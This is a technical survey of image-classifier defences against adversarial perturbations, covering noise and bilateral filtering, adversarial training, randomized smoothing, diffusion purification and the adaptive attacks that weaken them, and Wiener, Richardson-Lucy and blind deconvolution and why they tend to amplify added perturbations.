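Even with a network trained on filtered images, the filter alone gives almost no protection against an attacker who plans for it. It becomes useful when applied after noise. Under the L∞ attack, the accuracy gains from using the filter and the noise separately sum to 26 points, but using them together adds 36. The combination lowers clean accuracy by 6.6 points, less than the 11.5-point sum of their separate reductions.

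Much of this robustness disappears when the attacker accounts for the noise. A gradient from one noisy copy partly depends on that copy's noise, which will be different when the defender classifies the image. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages gradients over several copies to find a direction that works for most of them. EoT cut the combination's accuracy from 36.5% to 18.9%, although the attack used only two copies at each of its 50 steps. With more copies, accuracy might fall further. The 47.2% against Carlini-Wagner is even weaker evidence of robustness, because with κ at zero that attack produces images that are only just misclassified.

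Accuracy under the averaging attack rose to 30.8% with 50 filters instead of ten. A quick form of adversarial training without the preprocessor reached 40.3% on the same network.

The extra benefit from combining noise and filtering also did not appear on a second dataset, ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs. With a budget of about 4/255, accuracy under the L∞ attack was 27.0% with the filter, 38.2% with noise and 37.9% with noise followed by the filter. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the separate methods had already achieved most of the possible gain, but accuracy under attack was still far below the clean accuracy of about 87%.

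### Adversarial training with the preprocessor

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand attacks by attacking it during training. At each step, the defender runs a short attack on the current network and then adjusts its weights to classify the attacked images correctly. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ within the budget

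where L is the loss and y the correct label. If a cleaning step is in place during training, the network can also learn to resist perturbations that survive it. Fixed filtering in front of a finished network cannot do this. The drawback is computing time, since each training step includes an attack of many steps. Protection may also be poor against kinds of attack that the training did not include.

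Stalder and colleagues put their preprocessor in front of wide residual networks and trained them against ten-step PGD. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and with a version of AutoAttack that averages over noise.

| Network and training length | Preprocessor | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack averaging over noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | no | 87.4% | 58.3% | – |
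| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | yes | 86.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | no | 90.1% | 64.4% | – |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | yes | 90.5% | 73.1% | 70.9% |

Averaging over noise reduces the smaller network's gain from nine points to four and the larger network's from 8.7 to 6.5. The smaller network's gain comes with a one-point loss in clean accuracy.

Averaging also changes the comparison with the best earlier network. Stalder and colleagues' largest model reached 74.3% under AutoAttack, against 73.7% for a bigger network that others had trained for longer. Under the averaging version of the attack, their model reached 73.0%. The earlier network has no random preprocessor, so averaging gives its attacker no comparable advantage. Stalder and colleagues' model has a more secure advantage in training, where it used about 35% as much computation as the earlier network. It was less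 accurate on clean images, at 90.1% against 93.7%.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence. It leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filters alone. They argue that the filtered noiseless image is the preprocessor's average output because the noise averages to zero. That would be true for a linear filter such as Gaussian blur, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the noisy pixels, so the average of many filtered noisy images generally differs from the filtered clean one. The attack is therefore an approximation, but it still removed the unusually large gains seen at budgets above 8/255, leaving a smaller improvement. They attribute those large gains to gradients hidden by the filter.

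### Thin and thick regions of error

Stalder and colleagues explain geometrically why combining the two methods helps. The images within the attacker's budget form a ball around the clean image, and the network gets some of them wrong. These errors take up a fixed total volume, so the explanation depends on their shape.

An ideal filter moves every altered image back towards the clean one. If it halves the distance, an image at the edge of the ball ends up halfway to the centre, so the attacker can't reach errors near the edge. A thin thread of errors that extends almost to the centre can still defeat the filter. Adding noise is likely to move an image out of such a thread, but not out of a thick cluster of errors. If the total volume of errors is fixed, they can't easily form a cluster that is both thick and close to the clean image, so an attacker finds it harder to defeat both defences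 together.

The argument requires a filter that leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them, but real filters do neither reliably. The bilateral filter lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points in the experiment, and it enlarged a change of 8 levels to 14 in the earlier example with one raised pixel. The analysis also assumes well-separated classes and a network that makes no mistakes on clean images.

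Another difficulty is that the noise is much larger than the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.7, while noise with a variance of 0.032 has a typical norm of 9.9. The noise therefore moves the image far outside the ball, where the derivation assumes almost no errors. Training on noisy images may make that assumption roughly true, but the geometry doesn't guarantee it. The measurements are better evidence for the combination than the theory is.

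### Denoised smoothing

Randomized smoothing normally needs a network trained on noisy images, which is impractical for a large model that someone else has trained. Denoised smoothing runs the noisy image through a denoising network first, so the classifier receives something closer to an ordinary photograph. The certificate still applies because Cohen and colleagues' proof holds for any base classifier, including the denoiser and original classifier combined.

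The same reasoning covers a bilateral filter applied after the noise. If Stalder and colleagues' preprocessor took a vote over many noisy copies, it could provide certificates too, but it would lose the advantage of needing little computation. If the bilateral filter were applied before the noise, the certificate would cover changes to the filtered image, and the filter can enlarge the attacker's changes.

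Belousov and colleagues compared blur with denoising by a diffusion model on DINOv2. A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise a little at a time. The attacks were oblivious and had a budget of 3/255.

| Cleaning step | No attack | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
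| Diffusion, low noise | 95.5% | 46.3% | 2.2% |
| Diffusion, high noise | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

With high-noise diffusion, the attacks make almost no difference, but clean accuracy drops by 14 points. Its accuracy is 9.7 points higher than the blur's under SIA and 10.2 points lower without an attack, so its average accuracy is higher only if SIA has altered more than about half of the images. On PaliGemma's number questions, high-noise diffusion lowers clean accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 56.9% for the blur.

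### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification also adds noise and then removes it, but it uses the rebuilt image directly instead of certifying a vote. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It begins by shrinking the attacked image x_a slightly and adding Gaussian noise ε:

x(t) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε

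The time t sets the amount of noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many steps, and an ordinary classifier receives the result.

A common noise schedule has 1,000 steps. After 100 of them, α is about 0.90, so with pixels on a scale from −1 to 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 grey levels. An 8-level perturbation has shrunk to 7.6 levels. The noise makes fine patterns hard to distinguish from chance, although it does not erase the perturbation. The diffusion model then fills in likely detail.

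Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of attacked and clean images closer together. Enough noise makes them almost indistinguishable, but it also erases the subject of the picture. A second theorem bounds the distance between the rebuilt image and the clean one. The bound includes the full size of the original perturbation plus terms that grow with the diffusion time t, so it is smallest with no purification. The bound limits the damage purification can do, but doesn't prove that purification removes the attack.

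Other generative models can do the rebuilding. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, encode an image as several sets of numbers, from coarse features to fine detail. They replace each set z with

(1 − a) · z_image + a · z_random

where a is near 0 for coarse features and near 1 for detail. The decoder then produces a picture with the same general content but new details, and perhaps a car of a different colour. An attacker has to alter the coarse features to affect the result. Such a method suits tasks like recognising a type of car, but would be a poor choice for reading a number plate.

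### What stronger attacks did to the first results

DiffPure initially seemed to outperform adversarial training. Nie and colleagues reported improvements of up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet under AutoAttack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the original CIFAR-10 figure as 70.6%. The attacks were adaptive but depended on an approximate gradient.

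Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation to recover the gradient, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked a purifier with fewer denoising steps so that they could compute the gradient directly, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. All four attacks below had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

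| Attack on DiffPure | How the attacker obtains the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Replaces the purifier with a simple approximation | 81.5% |
| PGD averaging over noise | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened purifier | 63.6% |
| PGD averaging over noise | Shortened purifier | 46.8% |

The defence is the same in every row. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the general method behind the straight-through estimator, and attacks on purifiers also often use the identity function as the substitute. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works reasonably well for Gaussian blur and JPEG, which stay close to the identity, but poorly for diffusion models, which make larger structural changes even to clean images. A high score under BPDA is therefore weak evidence that diffusion purification is robust. GDMP,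 another diffusion purifier, scored 75.6% under BPDA but 24.1% under Lee and Kim's attack.

Even 46.8% is an upper bound. *ADBM* (2024) points out that the shortened purifier does not give the full gradient, and that a later evaluation with full gradients used too few attack steps or noise samples. By 2026, researchers had adopted stricter tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 noise samples per step, which takes 4,000 passes through the purifier and classifier for each image. *NADD* (2026) tests only 512 images because of the computation required. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between new purifiers could be due to chance.

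Coarse patterns remain a problem for purifiers. *TARO* (2026) tested purifiers with DiffBreak, an adaptive attack that uses low-frequency changes and limits how different the image looks instead of capping the change to each pixel. One-step denoising and a newer version of DiffPure both had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The purifier proposed in *TARO* was substantially more robust, but its own designers reported that result. The 0% is not directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.8% because the attacks had different limits.

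The noise calculation suggests why broad patterns survive denoising. Noise of 41 levels per pixel hides an 8-level change to a single pixel. But averaging over a 16-by-16-pixel block reduces the noise to 2.6 levels, while a uniform change to the block is still 7.6 levels. The denoiser can detect the changed brightness and may preserve it as part of the scene. *Shared Vulnerabilities* likewise finds that purifiers more often weaken or redirect a perturbation than restore the clean image.

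### Cost, clean accuracy and guarantees

The figures below come from different networks and datasets, so the accuracy columns show how much each method reduced accuracy in one test but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Computing cost | Clean accuracy, before and after | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Negligible | 94.9% to 90.8% (DINOv2) | None |
| Noise and ten bilateral filters | About 0.2% of a small WRN's computation, plus training | 74.5% to 67.9% (EfficientNet-B0) | None |
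| Randomized smoothing | 100 passes to predict, about 100,000 to certify, plus training | 67% after, at σ = 0.25 (ImageNet) | L2 radius, with high probability |
| Denoised smoothing, high noise | A denoiser for every noisy copy | 94.9% to 80.6% (DINOv2) | L2 radius, if it takes a vote |
| Diffusion purification | Often dozens of denoising steps per image | Falls as the noise increases | None for the predicted label |

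A certified L2 radius of 0.5 is small for a 224-by-224 colour image. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount, the radius covers a change of only up to a third of a grey level. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of 12.2, and changing each value in a 50-by-50-pixel patch by 100 levels gives a norm of 34. Randomized smoothing may still classify these images correctly, but its certificate doesn't cover them.

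## Deconvolution when the blur is known

Deconvolution recovers a sharp image from a blurred one by strengthening the fine detail that the blur weakened. If the defender knows the blur kernel, the calculation is simple in principle. But an ordinary adversarial perturbation is added to the image rather than blurring it, so deconvolution tends to strengthen the perturbation too.

### Dividing by the frequency response

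In the restoration model y = k ∗ x + n, the blur multiplies each wave in the sharp image x by the kernel's frequency response H(ω). If X, Y and N are the sizes of one such wave in the sharp image, the recorded image and the noise, then

Y = H · X + N

Dividing by H gives

Y/H = X + N/H

This is the inverse filter. It recovers the sharp image exactly when there is no noise, but it also divides any noise by H. For a Gaussian blur with σ = 1, H is 0.29 for stripes that repeat every four pixels (ω = π/2) and 0.0072 for the finest stripes, which repeat every two (ω = π). The inverse filter therefore multiplies noise by about 3.4 at the first frequency and by about 139 at the second.

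Rounding errors alone can ruin the inverse filter's result. Suppose someone blurs an image with the 5×5 kernel at σ = 1 and saves it in whole grey levels. The rounding errors have a standard deviation of 0.29 levels, but the inverse filter turns them into noise with a standard deviation of about 90 levels.

The inverse must also match the kernel that actually blurred the image. The five-weight kernel leaves the finest stripes at 2.3% of their original strength, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.7%, so dividing by the formula's response would make those stripes 3.2 times too strong. Some blurs have no inverse. The blur in the eight-pixel example, with weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, erases a pattern that alternates at every pixel, and no later calculation can recover the pattern's strength.

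### The Wiener filter

The Wiener filter, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, restores each wave only as far as the noise allows. It multiplies Y by a factor G, chosen to make the average squared error as small as possible. If the image has power P_x at a given frequency, the noise has power P_n, and the two are uncorrelated, the average squared error is

(1 − GH)² · P_x + G² · P_n

The first term is the error in the restored detail and the second is the noise that gets through. Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives

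G = H/(H² + K), with K = P_n/P_x

K is the noise-to-signal ratio. When K = 0, the formula becomes the inverse filter. Where H² is much smaller than K, G is close to H/K, so the filter suppresses waves that are mostly noise.

This version assumes a symmetric kernel, for which H is real. For other kernels, H is complex, and the numerator uses its complex conjugate instead. K can also vary with frequency, as in NV5 Geospatial's *WIENER_FILTER*, which divides the noise's power spectrum by that of the undegraded image. A single constant is simpler and needs less information. The table uses σ = 1 and K = 0.01.

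| Stripes repeat every | Blur, H | Inverse filter, 1/H | Wiener filter, H/(H² + K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.007 | 139 | 0.7 |
| 3 pixels | 0.11 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 pixels | 0.29 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 8 pixels | 0.73 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 16 pixels | 0.93 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The Wiener filter's gain is at most 1/(2√K), which is 5 here. It reaches this maximum where H = √K, for stripes that repeat about every 2.9 pixels.

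### Richardson-Lucy deconvolution

William Richardson and Leon Lucy independently developed a method that improves an estimate of the sharp image step by step. If x_j is the estimate after j steps, the next one is

x_{j+1} = x_j · [k̃ ∗ (y/(k ∗ x_j))]

where k̃ is the kernel k turned through 180 degrees, and the multiplication and division apply to each pixel separately. The method blurs the current estimate, divides the recorded image by the result, blurs these ratios and multiplies the estimate by them. A ratio above one means that the estimate is too dark nearby. If the estimate starts with no negative values, it never acquires any.

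If a row of pixels is at 100 except for a single pixel at 180, the blur from the eight-pixel example turns the values around that pixel into 100, 120, 140, 120, 100. Starting from a flat estimate of 100, the ratio at the centre is 1.4, and blurring the ratios gives a correction factor of 1.3 there. The centre rises to 130 after one step and 138 after two, and later steps move it closer to 180.

The update follows from an assumption about the noise. A camera sensor counts photons, and if the expected count is λ, the actual count has variance λ. A pixel that expects 100 photons is typically off by 10, and one that expects 10,000 by 100. Under this Poisson model, the most likely sharp image maximises

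Σ [y · log(k ∗ x) − k ∗ x]

and at that maximum, wherever x is positive, the correction factor equals one. An adversarial perturbation doesn't follow this model, since its budget is the same in dark and bright areas.

Running the method to its end would fit the noise too, so users normally stop early. For faint patterns on a flat background, starting from a flat estimate, the gain after j steps is approximately

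[1 − (1 − H²)ʲ]/H

With σ = 1, the gain for stripes that repeat every four pixels is 2.0 after 10 steps and 3.4 after 100, which is close to full restoration. For the finest stripes, the gain is only 0.07 after 10 steps and 0.7 after 100, but reaches 7 after 1,000. Stopping early therefore acts as regularisation, which keeps noise from dominating the solution. When H is very small, the gain is about jH, compared with H/K for the Wiener filter, so stopping after 100 steps gives the finest stripes about the same gain as a Wiener filter with K = 0.01.

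### Deblurring an image that was never blurred

In an ordinary attack, the defender receives x + δ, and there is no blur kernel to undo. Applying the Wiener filter anyway multiplies every wave in both x and δ by G, which is greater than one at most frequencies.

Suppose the image is a flat grey of 120 and the attacker adds vertical stripes of ±8 levels, each two pixels wide. On a pixel grid, this pattern is a pure wave with ω = π/2, so its gain comes directly from the table:

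clean: 120, 120, 120, 120

attacked: 128, 128, 112, 112

after the Wiener filter: 143, 143, 94, 94

after the inverse filter: 147, 147, 93, 93

The Wiener filter raises the perturbation from 8 levels to nearly 25. It also darkens the background by about 1%, because its gain at ω = 0 is 1/1.01. If the stripes are one pixel wide, the Wiener filter reduces them to 5.7 levels. The inverse filter raises the same stripes to over 1,100 levels, so software has to clip every pixel to black or white.

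With these settings, the Wiener filter amplifies every stripe pattern with a period between about 2.1 and 44 pixels. A defender can prevent this by setting K to at least 0.25, which keeps the gain at or below one, but the filter then sharpens very little.

Deblurring can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Suppose a linear classifier gives a clean image a score of +1 for "cat", based on patterns that repeat every 16 pixels, and an attack adds two-pixel stripes that lower the score by 0.8. Without cleaning, the score is +0.2 and the classifier still answers "cat". The Wiener filter multiplies the 16-pixel patterns by 1.07 and the stripes by 3.07, so the score becomes 1.07 − 2.46 = −1.39 and the classifier answers "dog".

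The Wiener filter also distorts images that have not been attacked. Where a sharp edge separates pixels with a value of 100 from pixels with a value of 180, the filter changes the two pixels beside the edge to about 40 and 237 and adds weaker ripples farther out on both sides. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may misclassify such an image.

Deblurring helps an adaptive attacker most, because the filter is linear and the attacker can compute its gradient exactly. If the perturbation consists of two-pixel stripes, a budget of 2.6 levels has the same effect with deblurring as a budget of 8 levels without it.

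If the camera blurred the scene, the result depends on when the attacker adds the perturbation. A printed pattern in front of the camera is part of the scene, so the lens blurs it and deconvolution restores it with everything else. If the attacker changes the image file afterwards, δ takes the place of the noise n, and deconvolution amplifies it while restoring the scene.

Neural networks that receive the blur kernel as an input show a similar effect. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022) added perturbations of at most 4 grey levels to blurred photographs, chosen to change the deblurred result as much as possible. On faces, the output PSNR of a network that applies Wiener deconvolution to learned features fell from 22.9 to 11.7 decibels, which means the typical error rose from about 18 grey levels to 67. A network that imitates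 gradient descent was much more stable, and its PSNR fell from 27.0 to 24.1 decibels.

Gandikota and colleagues also tried to make the deblurred image of a speed-limit sign read 90 instead of 50. The Wiener-based network was easier to attack when the kernel was 25 pixels wide than when it was 17 or 11. This fits the frequency calculation, since a wider blur has a smaller H and requires more amplification. Training both networks on images with random noise did not remove the problem.

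### Blurring first and deblurring afterwards

If a defender blurs an attacked image to remove the perturbation and then deblurs it with an exact inverse to recover the lost detail, the perturbation comes back too. The blur multiplies each wave by H and the inverse divides it by H, so the result is x + δ again, apart from rounding errors.

With the Wiener filter, the combined response is

H · H/(H² + K) = H²/(H² + K)

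With σ = 1 and K = 0.01, blurring and then deconvolving keeps 89% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every four pixels and 0.5% of the contrast of the finest stripes. The combination is therefore another low-pass filter, with a sharper cut-off than a Gaussian. It halves the contrast of stripes that repeat every 2.9 pixels. A Gaussian blur with σ = 0.55 does the same, but it keeps only 69% of the contrast of the four-pixel stripes and 23% of the contrast of the finest ones.

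The defender can move this cut-off by changing K. For example, raising K to 0.1 shifts the halfway point to stripes that repeat every 4.1 pixels.

The table shows what remains of several perturbations that start with a size of 8 levels, calculated using the Gaussian formula with σ = 1 and K = 0.01. Size means the standard deviation for random noise and the height for the other patterns.

| Perturbation | Blur only | Wiener filter only | Blur, then Wiener filter |
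|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.3 | 22 | 4.3 |
| One-pixel checkerboard | below 0.01 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
| Two-pixel checkerboard | 0.7 | 39 | 3.3 |
| Two-pixel stripes | 2.3 | 25 | 7.2 |
| Smooth bump, 10 pixels in standard deviation | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The combination keeps more of the scene's detail than blur alone, which should help clean accuracy. It removes the one-pixel checkerboard just as thoroughly, but it lets through three times as much of the two-pixel stripes and nearly five times as much of the two-pixel checkerboard. An adaptive attacker can use these two-pixel patterns, whereas a plain blur would require much broader ones.

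Unlike a blur alone, the combination can also enlarge the largest change. Its kernel has negative weights two pixels from the centre, so an attacker who matches the signs of the changes to the signs of the weights can turn changes of 8 levels into a change of about 16 levels at one pixel.

### Local Wiener filters

Direct tests of deconvolution as a defence against adversarial perturbations appear to be very rare. A related method increases an image's resolution instead of undoing a blur. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, 2019) argues that a restoration network can bring attacked images closer to natural ones, and reports strong results in a "grey-box" setting, where the attacker usually knows the classifier but not the defence. The results are therefore evidence about attacks that don't take the defence into account. Unlike a fixed inverse filter,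 a trained network can also add plausible new detail.

Some papers do include a "Wiener filter" among their defences, but the name often refers to a noise filter that doesn't deblur anything. Common software provides a local version. The function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, takes a window size and a noise power, but no blur kernel. MathWorks' *wiener2* likewise estimates the mean and standard deviation around each pixel and assumes additive noise. If the window has mean μ and variance v, and the noise has variance ν, the output for a pixel of value x is

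μ + (v − ν)/v · (x − μ)

or simply μ if v is smaller than ν. As the documentation of Octave Forge's *wiener2* explains, the filter smooths low-contrast regions more than high-contrast ones.

On a flat wall, random changes of ±8 levels give a variance of about 64. With ν = 64, the filter replaces each pixel with the local mean and removes nearly all of these changes. On fur with a standard deviation of 40 levels, the same changes bring the total variance to about 1,664. There the filter keeps 96% of each pixel's difference from the local mean, so it also keeps most of the perturbation. An attacker who plans for the filter can concentrate δ in such regions.

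If the user doesn't supply a noise value, SciPy estimates it as the average of the local variances over the whole image. This estimate includes the scene's own texture, so SciPy smooths a highly textured image more strongly even if nobody has attacked it.

### The Wiener results on DINOv2

Belousov and colleagues include a Wiener filter among the baselines for their dithering defence but do not specify which kind. The same group's earlier study, *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025), lists a Wiener filter with "size = 13", and its scores on unattacked images match the later ones on all four tasks. The local noise filter needs a single window size, whereas deconvolution needs a blur kernel and a value for K. The group therefore probably used a local filter with a 13×13 window, so the filter's results shouldn't count as evidence for deconvolution.

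The attacks were oblivious, with a budget of 3/255.

| Task and measure | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 92.9% | 74.3% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 71.7% | 62.8% | 53.7% | 37.9% |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Image retrieval, mean average precision | 82.2% | 77.5% | 71.7% | 53.8% |

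Accuracy on unattacked images was 2.1 points higher with the Wiener filter than with the Gaussian blur in the same study, but 14.3 points lower under PGD and 37.2 points lower under SIA. The blur therefore gives higher average accuracy if more than about 13% of images are attacked with PGD, or more than about 5% with SIA. One likely reason for the difference is that the local filter preserves the perturbation along with the object's edges and texture. The study's adaptive tests did not include the Wiener filter.

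### A Wiener filter for adversarial noise

The Wiener formula can also describe an ordinary attack correctly. With no blur, H = 1 at every frequency, and the filter becomes

G = 1/(1 + K) = P_x/(P_x + P_δ)

where P_δ is the power of the perturbation. G always lies between 0 and 1, so the filter never amplifies a wave. Where the image has nine times as much power as the perturbation, it keeps 90% of the wave, and where it has only a quarter as much, it keeps 20%.

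Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, built such a filter for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. A defender can't know the exact power of x or δ in a new image, so Kapoor and colleagues attacked 2,975 training images, computed G for each and used the average.

Averaging makes sense only if different perturbations have similar spectra, and Kapoor and colleagues found that they did. Perturbations computed on the network ICNet had a grid-shaped pattern in their spectra, whichever image or attack they came from, while those computed on another network, FCN, had a box-shaped pattern. Changing how ICNet resizes its internal data changed the grid, which suggests that the network's layers produce these patterns in the gradient.

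On attacked images, the filter raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by an average of about 6 percentage points for ICNet and 3 for FCN. On unattacked images, the overlap fell by only 0.5 points. A filter computed from one type of attack did slightly better, with gains of 8 and 3.4 points across all the attacks, so the method did not need examples of each attack beforehand. Non-local means, which averages similar small patches from different parts of an image, gained 5.8 points on ICNet but only 0.6 on FCN.

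Kapoor and colleagues mainly tested attacks on the network alone, but they also ran a white-box test with BPDA's approximate gradients. In that test, their filter still performed better than the other single methods, and adding non-local means improved it further. But a fixed linear filter, like a blur, has an exact gradient, so an attacker can compute the perturbation through the filter and shift it to frequencies where G is close to one. Such a perturbation may no longer have the spectrum the filter was designed for, because the spectral patterns come from attacks computed without the filter. The derivation also assumes that δ is uncorrelated with the image, even though the attacker computes δ from that image. Kapoor and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that perturbations often transfer, which supports it only indirectly.

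## Estimating an unknown blur, and attacks that are blurs

The Wiener filter and Richardson-Lucy deconvolution both need the blur kernel, but a defender who receives an image from someone else rarely knows it. Blind deconvolution estimates the kernel and the sharp image from the blurred image alone. An ordinary adversarial image has no blur to find, so a correct estimate of the kernel leaves the perturbation in place. Blind deconvolution is better suited to attacks that blur the image instead of adding a pattern to it.

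### Many explanations for one image

Blind deconvolution takes a recorded image y and estimates a sharp image x and a kernel k such that k ∗ x is close to y. The kernel's weights can't be negative, sum to one, and cover a small area compared with the image.

These conditions leave many solutions. Suppose y is a scene blurred by a Gaussian with σ = 5. A slightly soft scene (σ = 3) blurred with σ = 4 would give the same y, because the variances of successive blurs add (3² + 4² = 5²). A scene that looked exactly like y, recorded with no blur, would also give y. This is called the no-blur solution, in which x = y and k has a single 1 at its centre, and it fits every image perfectly.

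Choosing between solutions requires a prior, an assumption about which images are likely. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar except for occasional large jumps at edges. A common method therefore estimates x and k jointly by minimising

λ‖k ∗ x − y‖² + Σ|dᵢ|^α

where the dᵢ are the differences between neighbouring pixels of x, and λ sets how closely k ∗ x must match y. For natural images, α is usually between 0.5 and 0.8. An exponent below one makes a single large jump cheaper than several small jumps of the same total height, which should favour sharp edges.

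*Understanding and evaluating blind deconvolution algorithms* (Levin, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) showed why this usually fails. The table gives the penalty Σ|dᵢ|^α, with α = 0.5, for two rows of pixels before and after a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼.

| Pattern | Sharp row | Penalty | Blurred row | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 100, 100, 180, 180 | 8.9 | 100, 120, 160, 180 | 15.3 |
| Fine texture | 100, 100, 180, 100, 180, 100, 100 | 35.8 | 100, 120, 140, 140, 140, 120, 100 | 17.9 |

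The prior penalizes sharp edges less than blurred ones but sharp texture more than blurred texture, and photographs contain far more texture than clean edges. Levin and colleagues blurred a photograph with σ = 3 and compared the penalties for the sharp and blurred versions in small windows. The sharp version had the lower penalty only next to strong edges, in 3% of 15×15-pixel windows, 1% of 25×25 windows and none of the 45×45 windows.

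More elaborate priors of the same kind don't help, because the most likely image under each of them is completely flat. In a later article, *Understanding blind deconvolution algorithms* (2011), the group made the stronger claim that naive joint estimation with reasonable priors is guaranteed to fail.

### Estimating the kernel first

Fergus, Singh and colleagues had already run into this problem in practice in *Removing Camera Shake from a Single Photograph* (2006). Their first attempt at estimating the image and the blur together produced an image with only two tones. When they made the algorithm match y more closely, it returned the no-blur kernel.

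They solved this by estimating the kernel first, averaging over all the sharp images that could have produced y. For each kernel, the score is

p(y | k) = ∫ p(y | x, k) · p(x) dx

where p(x) is the prior probability of the image x. With the no-blur kernel and no noise, only one image fits, namely x = y. With a real blur, many images fit. The quarter-half-quarter blur, for example, erases one-pixel stripes, so x could contain them at any strength without changing y. The integral counts all these images, which offsets the advantage that joint estimation gives to the no-blur kernel.

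Levin and colleagues proved that, for a large enough image, the true kernel has the highest score. The proof works because a larger image provides more data while the kernel stays the same size. It assumes that the prior is correct and the noise is random and Gaussian.

With a simple Gaussian prior, the best estimate has a short formula. If P_x is the power that the prior expects a sharp image to have at some frequency, P_n is the noise power and |Y|² is the power in the recorded image, then

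H² = (|Y|² − P_n)/P_x

or zero if this is negative. If a sharp image should have a power of 100 at some frequency, the noise has 1 and the recorded image has 26, then H² = 0.25, so the blur must have halved the wave. This calculation treats each frequency separately and gives only the strength of the response, so a practical algorithm needs further constraints on the kernel.

### An alternating algorithm

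Fergus and colleagues' algorithm alternates between updating its estimates of the image and the kernel. For each unknown value it keeps a mean and a variance instead of a single best guess, so it can account for uncertainty about the image when it updates the kernel.

1. The user selects part of the photograph with many edges, gives a maximum kernel size and says whether the blur looks more horizontal or more vertical.
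2. The software undoes the camera's brightness curve, converts the selection to grey and computes the differences between neighbouring pixels. Convolution is linear, so the differences in y are those in x blurred by the same kernel.
3. It shrinks the selection until a 3×3 kernel can describe the blur, and starts with a short horizontal or vertical line as the kernel. With this kernel fixed, it makes a first estimate of the differences in x.
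4. It updates the estimate of x while averaging over the possible kernels, then updates the kernel while averaging over the possible images. It also re-estimates the noise level, which starts high and falls as the fit improves. These updates repeat until they make almost no difference.
5. It enlarges both estimates, uses them as the starting point at the next higher resolution and repeats step 4, up to full size.
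6. It sets very small kernel weights to zero and runs ten steps of Richardson-Lucy deconvolution on each colour channel of the whole photograph.

Working from coarse to fine helps the algorithm avoid poor solutions, especially when the blur is wide. In Levin and colleagues' comparison, this approach outperformed the other algorithms available in 2009. A drawback of using it as a cleaning step is that a person has to make the choices in step 1 for every image.

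It also assumes that one kernel describes the whole picture. Fergus and colleagues tested this by asking eight people to photograph a whiteboard with a black dot in each corner, and found that the four dots smeared very similarly. But Levin and colleagues measured camera shake and found that the assumption often failed, because real shake includes some rotation.

### A sharp image with a small perturbation

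For an ordinary attacked image, y = x + δ, the correct kernel is the single point, because x is already sharp. If the algorithm finds it, the last step above does nothing useful. With a single-point kernel, the Richardson-Lucy update becomes

x_{j+1} = x_j · (y/x_j) = y

so the method returns the attacked image after one step, with δ intact. Another restoration method might still reduce δ by treating it as noise, but that would be denoising, not deconvolution.

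The perturbation can even make the algorithm more likely to choose the single-point kernel. By the earlier inverse-filter calculation, a blur with σ = 1 would leave one-pixel stripes of ±8 levels only if the stripes in the sharp scene exceeded ±1,100 levels. Unless the algorithm treats the stripes as noise, it must estimate little or no blur.

The formula for H² shows when the estimate goes wrong. If the perturbation has power P_δ and the image matches the prior, then |Y|² is about P_x + P_δ, and

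H² = 1 + (P_δ − P_n)/P_x

When the assumed noise power equals P_δ, H is 1 at every frequency, meaning no blur. If the assumed noise is too low, the formula gives an H above 1. H can't exceed 1 for a kernel with non-negative weights that sum to one, so the closest permitted answer is again no blur. If the assumed noise is too high, H falls below 1 and the algorithm finds a blur that doesn't exist.

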